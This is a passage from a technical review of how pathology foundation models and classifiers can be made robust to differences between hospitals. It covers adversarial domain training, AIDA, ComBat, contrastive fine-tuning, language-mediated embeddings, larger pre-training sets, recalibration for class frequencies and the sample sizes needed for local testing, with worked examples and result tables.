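Adversarial training uses three networks. An encoder turns each patch into an embedding, a label predictor predicts the diagnosis from the embedding, and a domain classifier predicts the hospital from it. Training improves the domain classifier while changing the encoder to make the domain classifier fail. According to *Staining Invariant Features for Improving Generalization of Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, the underlying theory suggests that embeddings transfer best between datasets when they cannot be used to identify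 which dataset an image came from.

Asadi-Aghbolaghi, Darbandsari and colleagues (2024), in *Learning generalizable AI models for multi-center histopathology image classification*, give the loss as

L = L_p + L_adv

L_p penalises wrong diagnoses at the source hospital, which supplies labelled slides. L_adv penalises wrong guesses about the hospital. If D is the domain classifier's estimated probability that a patch came from the source hospital and not from the new, or target, hospital, then

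L_adv = −(average of log D over source patches) − (average of log(1 − D) over target patches)

If D is 0.99 for every source patch and 0.01 for every target patch, L_adv is 0.02. If the embeddings don't show whether a patch is source or target, and D is always 0.5, L_adv is 1.39.

Minimising this sum without modification would make the hospital easier to identify from the embeddings. A gradient reversal layer prevents this by multiplying the domain classifier's gradient by a negative constant, −λ, before it reaches the encoder. The domain classifier then minimises L_adv while the encoder minimises L_p − λL_adv. Researchers need images from the target hospital before training, but those images don't need diagnostic labels.

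The two parts of the encoder's loss conflict if hospital and diagnosis are linked. If one hospital had only low-grade tumours and the other only high-grade ones, any feature that separated the histotypes would also reveal the hospital.

An early study of prostate cancer, *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation for Classification of Histopathology Whole-Slide Images*, found adversarial training more robust than colour normalisation. Recent results are less encouraging. In *Mitigating Batch Effects in Histopathology via Language-Mediated Robust Embedding Generation*, Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026) applied adversarial training to six foundation models and tested them on hospitals left out of training. The AUC for recognising tumour patches fell for four of the six models on lung cancer slides and for five on lymph node slides. Jahanifar and colleagues compared 28 algorithms for coping with unfamiliar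 data and concluded that none suits every problem.

### AIDA and the Fourier transform

AIDA, the Vancouver group's method, combines adversarial training with a change to the training images. A Fourier transform describes an image as a sum of waves, each with an amplitude (its strength) and a phase (the position of its peaks). Differences in stain mainly affect the amplitudes, while the outlines of cells and glands depend more on the phases.

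AIDA combines the amplitudes of an unlabelled target patch with the phases of a labelled source patch, then converts the result back into an image. The new patch keeps the source patch's diagnosis. Because the same shapes appear with different amplitudes, the network should rely less on amplitude.

For example, the transform of a two-pixel image has only two terms, the sum and the difference of the two brightness values. The amplitude of each term is its size, and the phase is its sign.

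| Image | Left pixel | Right pixel | Sum | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source | 0.8 | 0.4 | 1.2 | +0.4 |
| Target | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.8 | −0.2 |
| Combined | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.8 | +0.2 |

The left pixel is still brighter, as in the source, but the overall brightness and contrast match the target's. Amplitude also reflects some biological features, such as how coarse the texture of the nuclei is, so this step could hide useful information as well.

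Asadi-Aghbolaghi and colleagues tested AIDA on four cancers. For each cancer, the source and target slides came from different hospitals. They used ResNet18, a small network first trained on photographs. The table gives balanced accuracy on the target slides.

| Training method | Ovarian (five histotypes) | Pleural | Bladder | Breast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 64.7% | 76.7% | 54.8% | 55.2% |
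| Stain augmentation | 67.1% | 76.8% | 57.7% | 57.6% |
| Macenko normalisation | 73.5% | 81.0% | 66.4% | 58.9% |
| Fourier step only | 70.3% | 77.2% | 74.5% | 60.8% |
| Adversarial training only | 74.2% | 79.7% | 73.2% | 60.5% |
| AIDA (both) | 75.8% | 82.6% | 77.7% | 74.1% |

AIDA scored highest on all four, but its lead over Macenko normalisation was not statistically significant for ovarian cancer (p = 0.15) or pleural cancer (p = 0.45). The p-values seem to reflect variation between training runs rather than between patients. The smallest, 0.00006, is what the test would give if AIDA had scored higher in all of 15 paired runs on the same slides.

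The ovarian target set had 60 patients, only four of whom had low-grade serous carcinoma. One more correct diagnosis among those four would raise balanced accuracy by five points, about twice AIDA's lead over Macenko normalisation. A version of AIDA trained in Vancouver later scored 79.7% in Amsterdam, so it can work at another hospital. That score alone does not show how much the adversarial training or the Fourier step contributed.

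Retraining the tissue encoder CTransPath with AIDA had mixed results. On the ovarian target slides, balanced accuracy rose from 49.4% with the frozen encoder to 80.9% with the retrained one, although some of that gain could come simply from training the encoder on ovarian slides. On the bladder slides, retraining lowered balanced accuracy from 79.9% to 63.4%.

### ComBat

ComBat is a statistical method for removing differences between batches of data, originally developed for measurements of gene activity. Murchan, Ó Broin and colleagues (2024), in *Deep feature batch correction using ComBat for machine learning applications*, applied it to embeddings, with each hospital as a batch. For each number Y in an embedding, they assumed

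Y = α + γ + δε

Here α is the overall average, γ is the hospital's offset, δ is its spread and ε is the remaining variation. ComBat has three steps:

1. Estimate the offset and spread of every number in the embedding at each hospital.
2. Shrink these estimates. ComBat assumes that a hospital's offsets cluster around a common value, and moves each estimate towards it. The less data an estimate is based on, the further it moves.
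3. Remove the hospital's effects: corrected value = (Y − α − γ)/δ + α.

If α is 5, γ is 1 and δ is 2, a value of 8 becomes (8 − 5 − 1)/2 + 5 = 6.

ComBat shrinks its estimates of hospital offsets to avoid removing chance differences, but it shrinks them too little if patches count as independent. Suppose a hospital has 30 patients with 500 patches each, ρ is 0.64 as in the worked example, and the standard deviation is 1 for patches and 0.2 for hospital offsets. If the 15,000 patches are treated as independent, ComBat keeps 99.8% of the measured offset. The effective sample size is only about 47, which justifies keeping 65%. Murchan and colleagues applied ComBat to individual patches, so it may have removed some chance differences between patients along with the hospital effects.

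On colon cancer slides from The Cancer Genome Atlas, ComBat lowered the AUC for identifying the hospital from 0.960 to 0.506 with one of three encoders. The AUC for predicting microsatellite instability barely changed, from 0.667 to 0.669. Race and response to treatment became harder to predict. Both were linked to the hospital, so predictions made before the correction probably relied partly on the hospital's signature.

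The result for microsatellite instability is encouraging but comes from an easy case, because instability was not significantly associated with the hospital. When a biological trait is associated with the hospital, ComBat can remove real biological differences. In the worked example, low-grade patches average −1 and high-grade patches +1. If two hospitals use identical techniques but one treats mostly low-grade tumours and the other mostly high-grade, their averages differ only because of the mix of diagnoses, and ComBat removes that difference.

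| Share of each hospital's main histotype | Hospital averages before correction | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 and 0 | 84% | 84% |
| 75% | −0.5 and +0.5 | 84% | 75% |
| 90% | −0.8 and +0.8 | 84% | 62% |
| 100% | −1 and +1 | 84% | 50% |

In the last row, both histotypes average 0 after correction, so a classifier could do no better than chance. Statisticians can add a term for the diagnosis to ComBat's model, but this does not help when hospital and diagnosis coincide completely, or with new patients whose diagnosis is unknown. A new hospital also has to supply a batch of slides before anyone can estimate its offset.

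### Fine-tuning with matched images

A more direct approach is to retrain the encoder on images of the same tissue stained or scanned in different ways. A hospital's staining and scanning cannot be correlated with diagnosis in such images, because every version shows the same tissue. *Pathology Foundation Models are Scanner Sensitive* (Carloni, Brattoli and colleagues, 2025) applied this idea to scanners with a method called ScanGen, but only to predict EGFR mutations in lung cancer and without changing the encoder. Two studies from 2026 changed the encoders.

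The first, *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning*, appeared in July and covered ten foundation models. Fine-tuning raised their average score on the PathoROB version of the Robustness Index from 0.72 to 0.87. Before fine-tuning, Phikon-v2's embeddings of the lymph node slides clustered by hospital rather than by the presence of tumour. Three hospitals with the same model of scanner shared one cluster, which suggests that much of the hospital signature came from the scanner. After fine-tuning, the embeddings clustered by tumour instead, although none of these hospitals had supplied training images.

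Waiv, the company behind the study, released two of the fine-tuned models but did not disclose the training pairs or the loss function, so other researchers cannot reproduce the method or check what it removes.

The second study, *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance*, appeared in November and describes its method, SPECTRA, in full. The researchers fine-tune the model on PLISM, the Tokyo collection that shows the same tissue in every combination of 13 stains and seven scanners. At each step, they choose two of these combinations and 900 positions on the slide. For each patch from one combination, the model has to find the patch at the same position among the 900 from the other. All 900 candidates share a stain and a scanner, so the model cannot use these hospital-like differences to identify the match.

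In its basic form, the loss for patch i is

L = −log [exp(sᵢᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(sᵢⱼ/τ)]

where sᵢⱼ is the cosine similarity between patch i and candidate j, the sum includes all candidates, and τ is 0.07. If there were only one wrong candidate, with a similarity of 0.7, and the match had a similarity of 0.9, the loss would be 0.06. With the two similarities swapped, it would be 2.9. The researchers average this loss over two summaries of each patch and adjust the weight of wrong candidates that seem to show the same type of tissue. They train small added components, equivalent to less than 5% of the encoder's parameters, and leave the rest unchanged.

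The table compares the two studies. The starting scores come from the November study. The last column gives that study's average AUC on 38 tasks from CPTAC, including mutations, immune type and tumour grade.

| Encoder | Index before | Index after, July | Index after, November | CPTAC AUC before and after, November |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phikon-v2 | 0.470 | 0.806 | 0.836 | 0.649, 0.687 |
| OpenMidnight 1.1 | 0.600 | – | 0.888 | 0.660, 0.678 |
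| UNI2 | 0.757 | 0.908 | 0.907 | 0.675, 0.698 |
| Midnight-12k | 0.759 | 0.924 | 0.908 | 0.664, 0.690 |
| H-optimus-0 | 0.800 | 0.917 | 0.906 | 0.673, 0.690 |
| Virchow | 0.815 | – | 0.890 | 0.661, 0.684 |
| Virchow2 | 0.861 | 0.918 | 0.909 | 0.679, 0.688 |

In November, the index rose by between 0.048 and 0.366, and six of the seven encoders ended with an index close to 0.9. These gains are somewhat inflated because the researchers used the same index to choose which stage of training to keep.

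Fine-tuning slightly lowered some measures of class accuracy. On PathoROB's slides from The Cancer Genome Atlas, the share of a patch's nearest neighbours with the same diagnosis fell by one to three percentage points for every encoder. Averaged over PathoROB's three datasets, the balanced accuracy of nearest-neighbour classifiers changed by no more than half a point. The F1 score of these classifiers fell more, by 2.5 to 10.9 points, on a separate set of patches from the same archive with 32 classes. The encoders may have lost shortcuts or useful biological information, and the experiments cannot distinguish the two. For four of the seven encoders, the predicted probabilities also became less reliable on average, which could matter for diagnoses that depend on a fixed threshold.

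### Embeddings made from written descriptions

Zhang, Wu and colleagues took a different approach in June 2026 with GLMP, which turns images into text and the text into embeddings:

1. Virchow2's embeddings sort a slide's patches into ten groups of similar tissue.
2. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a multimodal language model, receives 25 patches from each group and describes their cells and tissue structure. The prompt instructs it to leave out technical artefacts.
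3. A text encoder turns each description into an embedding.
4. Each patch receives a weighted average of the ten embeddings, with more weight for the groups it most resembles.

The descriptions removed most of the hospital signature. On lymph node slides from two hospitals, a classifier identified the hospital with 62% accuracy from GLMP's embeddings and almost 100% from Virchow2's. When the researchers also asked about stain colour and focus in the prompt, accuracy with GLMP rose to 73%.

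A further experiment linked hospital to diagnosis in the training data. In the most extreme training set, all 3,200 normal patches came from Radboud and all 3,200 tumour patches came from Utrecht. The test set reversed this link, with tumour patches from Radboud and normal patches from Utrecht. Classifiers built on ordinary pathology encoders had AUCs close to zero, meaning they almost always ranked normal patches as more likely to be tumour than actual tumour patches. GLMP remained nearly perfect. Macenko normalisation improved the other encoders, but they still performed worse than GLMP.

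On lung cancer slides from three hospitals, every model, including GLMP, got worse as the link grew stronger. Only GLMP had an AUC above 0.5 when the link was strongest.

GLMP had little or no advantage over pathology encoders when the training data had not been manipulated. In tests on hospitals left out of training, its AUC on the lung slides was 0.891, slightly ahead of the best pathology encoder at 0.881. On the lymph node slides its AUC was 0.971, below all seven pathology encoders (0.980 to 0.993). This may be because a description can leave out details that help to recognise tumour.

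These tests used only 56 lymph node slides and 30 lung slides, all from public collections that Gemini's training data might have included. The researchers added two newer collections to guard against this, but used them to test hospital recognition, not diagnosis. Performance also depends on the language model. In a separate test of tumour recognition, accuracy was 91% with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 74% with the weaker Gemini 2.0 Flash.

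### Whether a better robustness score improves diagnosis

A large rise in the Robustness Index can have little effect on classification. On the lymph node slides in the November study, Phikon-v2's index rose from 0.023 to 0.775, but the balanced accuracy of nearest-neighbour classifiers rose only from 95.5% to 96.5%. Accuracy was already high, so it had little room to improve.

A model can also have a good index and still retain the hospital signature. In tests by Zhang, Wu and colleagues, Virchow2's index on lymph node slides was 0.773, close to GLMP's 0.789, yet the hospital could still be identified almost perfectly from Virchow2's embeddings.

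Slide-level results improved after fine-tuning. The average AUC on the CPTAC tasks rose by between 0.009 and 0.038 in the November study, and the average score on 63 slide-level tasks rose from 54.9 to 56.6 out of 100 in the July study. Encoders whose index rose more also tended to gain more on the CPTAC tasks. The correlation was about 0.7 across the seven encoders, but only about 0.3 without Phikon-v2.

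The individual tasks are less encouraging for diagnosis:

- The AUC for distinguishing the two main types of lung cancer was already about 0.99 and changed by at most 0.002.
- The AUC for the grade of squamous cell lung cancer fell for all seven encoders, by an average of 0.045.
- In the July study, agreement on prostate cancer grades rose for five encoders and fell for five, and the average stayed at 0.96 (weighted kappa).

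Some of the gains have no practical value. For example, one encoder's AUC for predicting a mutation in squamous cell lung cancer rose from 0.395 to 0.448, but both figures are worse than guessing. Neither study tested ovarian histotypes.

Each slide-level task also drew its training and test patients from the same collection. Neither study trained diagnostic classifiers on one hospital's slides, with and without fine-tuning the encoder, and compared their performance on another hospital's slides. The July study acknowledges that the index does not directly measure how robust a model is to a change of hospital, and the November study describes its evidence as "not diagnostic accuracy".

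*HASD* (2025) adapts slide-level models to new collections. When grading the protein HER2 on outside data, it scored an average of 79.9, compared with 75.8 for an unadapted model and 75.3 with Reinhard normalisation. Its score was still 6.2 points lower than on familiar data.

### Patient variation within one hospital

Most of these methods use the hospital, stain or scanner to determine what to remove. ComBat subtracts the same offset from every patient at a hospital, so the differences between those patients remain. AIDA's domain classifier likewise distinguishes only two classes, source and target.

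Contrastive fine-tuning might reduce the part of the variation within a hospital that comes from staining slides on different days. In the worked example, the patient variance is 0.64. If 0.16 of that came from slide preparation and the rest from the tumours themselves, removing the 0.16 entirely would raise accuracy on new patients from 84% to 86% for single patches, and from 89% to 93% for averages of 1,000 patches. The differences between tumours would remain, and the contrastive loss might even strengthen them, because it rewards an encoder for telling one piece of tissue from another.

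GLMP's descriptions also keep these differences. If one patient's low-grade tumour has unusually large nuclei, an accurate description will mention them.

Adversarial training can target variation between patients directly. In *Learning Domain-Invariant Representations of Histological Images*, Lafarge, Pluim and colleagues (2019) treated every slide as a separate domain and trained the encoder to remove information about which slide a patch came from. This suits detecting dividing cells, one of their tasks, because a single slide contains both dividing and non-dividing cells.

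*Multi-scale Domain-adversarial Multiple-instance CNN for Cancer Subtype Classification with Unannotated Histopathological Images* (2020) extends domain-adversarial training to whole-slide diagnosis. It treats each patient as a domain to make the model ignore how each patient's slide was stained. But a patient normally has only one histotype, so an encoder that removed all information about the patient's identity would also remove information about the histotype.

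Researchers could test the 2026 methods on this problem by rerunning the existing PANDA-PLUS-Bench with each encoder before and after fine-tuning. All nine prostate slides in the benchmark come from one hospital. If accuracy on new slides rose while accuracy within slides stayed the same, the method would have reduced the effect of differences between slides at that hospital, whether these came from the tumours or from slide preparation.

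## Trials of broader training data and local adaptation

Recolouring slides and fine-tuning encoders leave the diagnostic training set as it is. Researchers can instead train a model on slides from more patients and hospitals, or adjust a trained model to the hospital that will use it.

### More patches or more slides

Aben, de Jong and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Large-Scale Training of Pathology Foundation Models*, compared two ways of enlarging a pre-training set. They pre-trained a small encoder on about 10,000 slides from The Cancer Genome Atlas, and again on random subsets. Each run used about 100 million patches, so only the number of slides differed. In a second experiment, they sampled from the whole archive but limited the number of distinct patches, which they repeated until training ended.

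They then trained simple classifiers on the embeddings for five tasks. Four used images from outside the archive, of breast tumours, colorectal tissue, colorectal polyps and lymph nodes. The fifth was to predict defects in the gene TP53 from the archive's own slides.

| Slides available | Distinct patches | Balanced accuracy, average of four outside tasks | Balanced accuracy, TP53 |
|---|---|---|---|
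| None (untrained encoder) | – | 58% | 50% |
| 108 | about 100 million | 79% | 56% |
| about 1,000 | about 100 million | 80% | 59% |
| about 3,000 | about 100 million | 83% | 61% |
| about 10,000 | about 100 million | 83% | 62% |
| about 10,000 | 1,000 | 80% | 53% |
| about 10,000 | 10,000 | 82% | 54% |
| about 10,000 | 100,000 | 81% | 57% |
| about 10,000 | 1 million | 81% | 61% |

On the outside tasks, 10,000 patches from across the archive were at least as useful as 100 million patches from 108 slides. The differences are small, though. The breast tumour test had only 132 images, so chance alone could move the four-task average by about two points. Accuracy on TP53 rose steadily with the number of slides and the number of patches, probably because the test slides came from the same archive.

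Aben and colleagues conclude that encoders need training data from more varied sources to improve much further on outside images. Their experiment supports this only indirectly, because it did not compare training on few hospitals with training on many. Even a random 1% of the archive includes many hospitals and cancer types.

Enda, Oda and colleagues (2025), in *Transfer Learning Strategies for Pathological Foundation Models*, trained diagnostic classifiers on 10, 25, 100 or 500 patches from each of 254 patients with one of five types of brain tumour. They tested the classifiers on other patients in the local dataset and on 698 cases from EBRAINS, an external collection.

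| Encoder | Change in local balanced accuracy, 10 to 500 patches | Change in external balanced accuracy, 10 to 500 patches |
|---|---|---|
| UNI, frozen | +4 points | about +1 point |
| Prov-GigaPath, frozen | +6 points | −1 point |
| Network with no pre-training | +46 points | +13 points |

The extra patches helped the network with no pre-training a great deal, because it had to learn what tissue looks like. The foundation models gained little. At the worked example's ρ of 0.64, increasing the number of patches from 10 to 500 for each of 254 patients would raise the effective sample size only from 376 to 396. UNI reached an external balanced accuracy of 74% with ten patches per patient, while the older encoder CTransPath reached 68% when fine-tuned on 500 patches per patient.

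### Adding patients from other hospitals

In *Deep learning from routine histology improves risk stratification for biochemical recurrence*, Grisi, Faryna and colleagues (2026) trained models to predict how soon signs of prostate cancer would return after surgery. To test the effect of adding patients from elsewhere, they first trained on 508 patients from Radboud in the Netherlands, then added 298 from The Cancer Genome Atlas, whose slides came from many hospitals and scanners.

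The table gives the concordance index, the probability that a model correctly ranks two patients by time to recurrence. Guessing would score 0.5. The external figures are averages over patient groups from the United States, Brazil and Cologne.

| Encoder | Slides in pre-training | New Radboud patients, trained on Radboud | External, trained on Radboud | New Radboud patients, trained on both | External, trained on both |
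|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prost40M | about 2,000, prostate only | 0.65 | 0.57 | 0.72 | 0.68 |
| UNI | over 100,000 | 0.68 | 0.64 | 0.66 | 0.63 |
| H-optimus-0 | 500,000 | 0.67 | 0.63 | 0.65 | 0.63 |
| Virchow2 | 3.1 million | 0.69 | 0.68 | 0.71 | 0.66 |

When the training patients came from only one hospital, the encoder pre-trained only on prostate tissue performed worst on external patients. Adding patients to the training set raised its performance to that of the best foundation model. The foundation models did not improve on average, and Virchow2 became significantly worse on the American patients.

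The researchers argue that a foundation model needs less variety in later training because it has already learned from varied slides. This explanation fits the results, but the four encoders also differ in size and design. Prost40M has 22 million parameters and H-optimus-0 has 1.1 billion. The extra patients also made the training set 59% larger, and Prost40M improved on new Radboud patients too. Adding 298 more Radboud patients instead would have shown how much of the gain came from variety.

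All four encoders did better in Cologne after the addition. Cologne and The Cancer Genome Atlas both have more high-grade tumours than Radboud, so a closer match in patients could explain the gain even if staining had no effect.

### Whether larger pre-training sets make encoders more robust

Among the 20 encoders tested in PathoROB, those trained on more data tended to have higher robustness scores, with a correlation of 0.69. With so few encoders, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.3 to 0.9.

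A single encoder can also change such a figure considerably. The next table lists published slide counts and the PathoROB index on lymph node slides for ten encoders that learned only from images. Grisi and colleagues measured the index in their study of CRoMa.

| Encoder | Slides in pre-training | PathoROB index, lymph nodes |
|---|---|---|
| Prost40M | about 2,000 | 0.02 |
| Phikon | 6,000 | 0.01 |
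| Midnight-12k | 12,000 | 0.48 |
| UNI | 100,000 | 0.11 |
| Prov-GigaPath | 171,000 | 0.38 |
| UNI2 | 350,000 | 0.52 |
| H-optimus-0 | 500,000 | 0.66 |
| Hibou-L | 1.1 million | 0.01 |
| Virchow | 1.5 million | 0.75 |
| Virchow2 | 3.1 million | 0.81 |

The rank correlation between the two columns is 0.68, but it would be 0.93 without Hibou-L. Adding CONCH, which also learned from captions and scored 0.66 after training on about 21,000 slides, would lower the correlation to 0.59.

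The relationship was weaker or absent in other comparisons. Zhang, Li and Zhang saw no gain from larger training sets when models had to match tissue across slides and hospitals. But they compared only five pathology encoders, too few for even a correlation of 0.69 to be statistically significant.

Neidlinger, El Nahhas and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking foundation models as feature extractors for weakly-supervised computational pathology*, measured accuracy instead of robustness. They tested 19 foundation models on 31 tasks, using patients from hospitals that had contributed data to none of the models. Correlations between performance and the size or variety of the pre-training set ranged from 0.29 to 0.74. The only two significant correlations were for tasks about tissue appearance, with the number of patients (0.73) and the number of tissue sites (0.74) in that set.

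Neidlinger and colleagues suggest that the diversity of training data matters more than its volume. But performance correlates almost equally with both, so the correlations cannot separate their effects. Better evidence is that CONCH, trained on 1.1 million captioned images, outperformed BiomedCLIP, trained on 15 million, though data quality and training method could also explain that result.

*Diversity Over Scale* (2025) makes a similar claim for Athena, an encoder from the German company Paicon that was trained on about 410 patches from each of 282,000 slides, collected in 24 countries. The researchers then trained classifiers for the protein HER2 on two American collections and tested them on six others. Athena's average score was 0.80, compared with 0.71 for Virchow and 0.70 for Hibou-L, both trained on over a million slides. But UNI, trained on about 1,000 patches from each of 100,000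 slides, also scored 0.80, and H-optimus-0 scored 0.83. The researchers did not measure diversity or train a version of Athena on less varied data for comparison.

Which of two encoders performs better can depend on the measure. Virchow2 was trained on twice as many slides as Virchow and has a higher PathoROB index, but in Ebbert and Della Corte's prostate benchmark it was 47% accurate on new slides, compared with 51% for Virchow. The nine prostate slides all came from one hospital, so the benchmark doesn't compare hospitals as PathoROB does. With so few slides, the four-point difference could also be chance.

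In *The Good, the Bad, and the Brittle*, Yajnik, Asif and Minhas (2026) tested twelve foundation models on images with eleven kinds of realistic distortion. Medium-sized models such as UNI2 and Virchow2 were at least as resilient as larger ones. This result concerns the number of parameters in a model, not the number of slides used to train it.

Training method may matter as much as scale. In *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning*, fine-tuning raised Prov-GigaPath's average PathoROB index from 0.62 to 0.89. Virchow2, which was pre-trained on 18 times as many slides, scored 0.86 without this fine-tuning.

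None of these comparisons isolates the effect of the number of hospitals, because developers with more slides usually also have more hospitals, newer methods and larger networks. A controlled trial would train the same encoder on slides from 2, 10 or 50 hospitals, keeping the number of slides, the number of patients and the mix of cancers the same.

### Adapting a classifier with local patients

A hospital can also adapt a classifier using its own patients. How many it needs depends on how much of the model it changes.

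A hospital can adjust a model's threshold using data from only a few patients. In the worked example, moving the threshold from 0 to 1 would raise balanced accuracy on the new hospital's patches from 74% to 84%. With many patches from five local patients of each histotype, the hospital could estimate the new threshold with a standard error of 0.25, and balanced accuracy would average about 83%. Five patients per histotype are enough here because the example has only one measurement and a constant offset.

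Retraining an encoder means estimating millions of parameters, and data from only a few patients can easily skew those estimates. Enda and colleagues compared fine-tuning the whole UNI encoder with linear probing, which trains only a final layer on the frozen embeddings. Balanced accuracy on local patients was about the same, at 87% with fine-tuning and 88% with linear probing. Linear probing was significantly better on the external cases, where it recognised 59% of astrocytomas with a mutation in an IDH gene, compared with 34% for the fine-tuned model.

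Low-rank adaptation is a compromise. It keeps each of the encoder's weight matrices W frozen and adds the product of two thin matrices:

W′ = W + BA

If W has 1,024 rows and 1,024 columns, B might have 8 columns and A 8 rows. Training then adjusts 16,384 numbers instead of 1,048,576, or about 1.6% as many. In *Low-Rank Adaptations for increased Generalization in Foundation Model features*, Bøe, Kleppe and colleagues (2026) combined a variant of this method with strong image augmentation. Models with the adapter showed fewer signs of dataset-specific information. This is evidence that the combination improves general robustness, but not that it adapts a model to a particular hospital.

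Little direct evidence exists on how many local patients are enough for retraining. Chai and colleagues found their sarcoma models more robust when training included a small number of slides with varied stains, but they did not test adapting a model to one hospital. Neidlinger and colleagues trained classifiers from scratch on 75, 150 or 300 patients and tested them on outside patients. Performance was fairly stable between 75 and 150. The best encoder changed with the number of patients, so the one that performs best on a large benchmark may not be best for a hospital's own small dataset.

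### Recalibration and class frequencies

Recalibration leaves the encoder unchanged and adjusts the classifier's outputs so that its probabilities match how often it is right. Temperature scaling, the simplest method, divides every raw output by the same number t before converting the outputs to probabilities. This changes the classifier's confidence but never its diagnosis. For example, if the raw outputs for two histotypes are 2 and 1, the probabilities are 0.73 and 0.27 without scaling, and 0.62 and 0.38 with t = 2.

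Correcting for new class frequencies can change the diagnosis. By Bayes' theorem, if each histotype looks the same at both hospitals, the corrected probability is

new probability ∝ old probability × (new frequency / old frequency)

Suppose a classifier trained at natural frequencies gives a tumour a probability of 0.6 for high-grade serous carcinoma and 0.4 for endometrioid. These histotypes make up 68% and 11% of the Leeds training slides, and 42% and 23% of the OCEAN slides.

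| | High-grade serous | Endometrioid |
|---|---|---|
| Original probability | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| New frequency / old frequency | 42/68 = 0.62 | 23/11 = 2.09 |
| Product | 0.37 | 0.84 |
| Corrected probability | 0.37/1.21 = 0.31 | 0.84/1.21 = 0.69 |

The most likely diagnosis switches to endometrioid, although the image is the same.

The old frequencies must be the ones effectively used in training. The actual Leeds classifiers were trained with extra weight on rare histotypes, as if all five were about equally common. For such a classifier, both old frequencies would be 20%, and the corrected probabilities would be 0.73 for high-grade serous and 0.27 for endometrioid. Using 68% and 11% instead would shift the diagnosis in the wrong direction.

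Godau, Kalinowski and colleagues (2023), in *Deployment of Image Analysis Algorithms under Prevalence Shifts*, combined this correction with recalibration. They divided the model's raw outputs by t and added a separate constant for each class. They fitted t and the constants on labelled images from development, weighting each class by the ratio of its new frequency to its old one. The hospital only has to supply an estimate of its class frequencies, for example from medical records.

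A recalibration method that combines temperature scaling with estimated class frequencies was tested on 30 medical image tasks, including X-rays, endoscopy and microscopy. With temperature scaling alone, the predicted probabilities became less accurate the more class frequencies changed. The full method kept them accurate even when the most common class was ten times as frequent as the rarest. For tasks with two classes, it reduced the error rate by an average of 25% compared with no recalibration. It also worked when the estimated frequencies were slightly wrong.

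The researchers created these shifts by resampling images from the same dataset, so each class looked the same before and after. At a real hospital, staining may also differ. If the local stain already biases the classifier towards endometrioid, a correction in the same direction will add to the error. Godau and colleagues therefore still recommend testing on images from the new hospital.

### Testing on different local patients

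An adapted model needs a test on local patients who played no part in the adaptation. The retraining of AIDA in Amsterdam, with extra slides from misdiagnosed patients, shows how easily the two groups can get mixed up. A hospital could avoid this as follows:

1. Choose patients at random or take them consecutively, without looking at the model's predictions, and confirm their diagnoses with antibody stains where necessary.
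2. Divide the patients into an adaptation group and a test group, keeping all of each patient's slides together.
3. Use only the adaptation group to retrain the model, recalibrate it and choose thresholds.
4. Run the original and adapted models once on the test group.

If the hospital has too few patients to form two groups, it can use cross-validation, adapting the model repeatedly and testing each version on the patients left out. It has to repeat every step of the adaptation in each round, including the choice of threshold. The result estimates how well the procedure works, not the exact accuracy of the final model.

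The test group has to be large enough to give a useful answer. Suppose a model is right for 16 of 20 patients, or for 160 of 200. Both results are 80%, but their precision is very different. The Wilson interval, which works better than the usual formula in small samples, is

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

where p is the observed accuracy, n is the number of patients and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence.

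| Correct diagnoses | Accuracy | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| 16 of 20 patients | 80% | 58–92% |
| 160 of 200 patients | 80% | 74–85% |

A test on 20 patients can reveal a complete failure, but it cannot distinguish an accuracy of 70% from one of 90%. A confidence interval of five percentage points either way would require about 250 patients, counting each patient once regardless of the number of slides.

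Testing both models on the same patients makes the comparison more precise. Suppose the adapted model corrects 16 of the original's errors among the 200 patients and makes 6 new ones. Its accuracy is then five points higher, with a margin of error of about 4.5 points. With a separate group of 200 for each model, the margin would be about eight points.

Measuring accuracy on rare histotypes takes more patients than the overall figure suggests. If low-grade serous carcinoma makes up 5% of cases, 200 consecutive patients will include about ten with it. If the model is right for eight of those ten, the interval for that histotype runs from 49 to 94%. Balanced accuracy is also imprecise, because it gives these ten patients as much weight as the 140 with high-grade serous carcinoma. At 80% accuracy for every histotype, its margin of error would be about nine points with the usual mix of patients,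 and 5.5 points with 40 patients of each histotype. A hospital could add rare cases from its archive, but would then have to reweight the results to estimate accuracy for its usual mix of patients.
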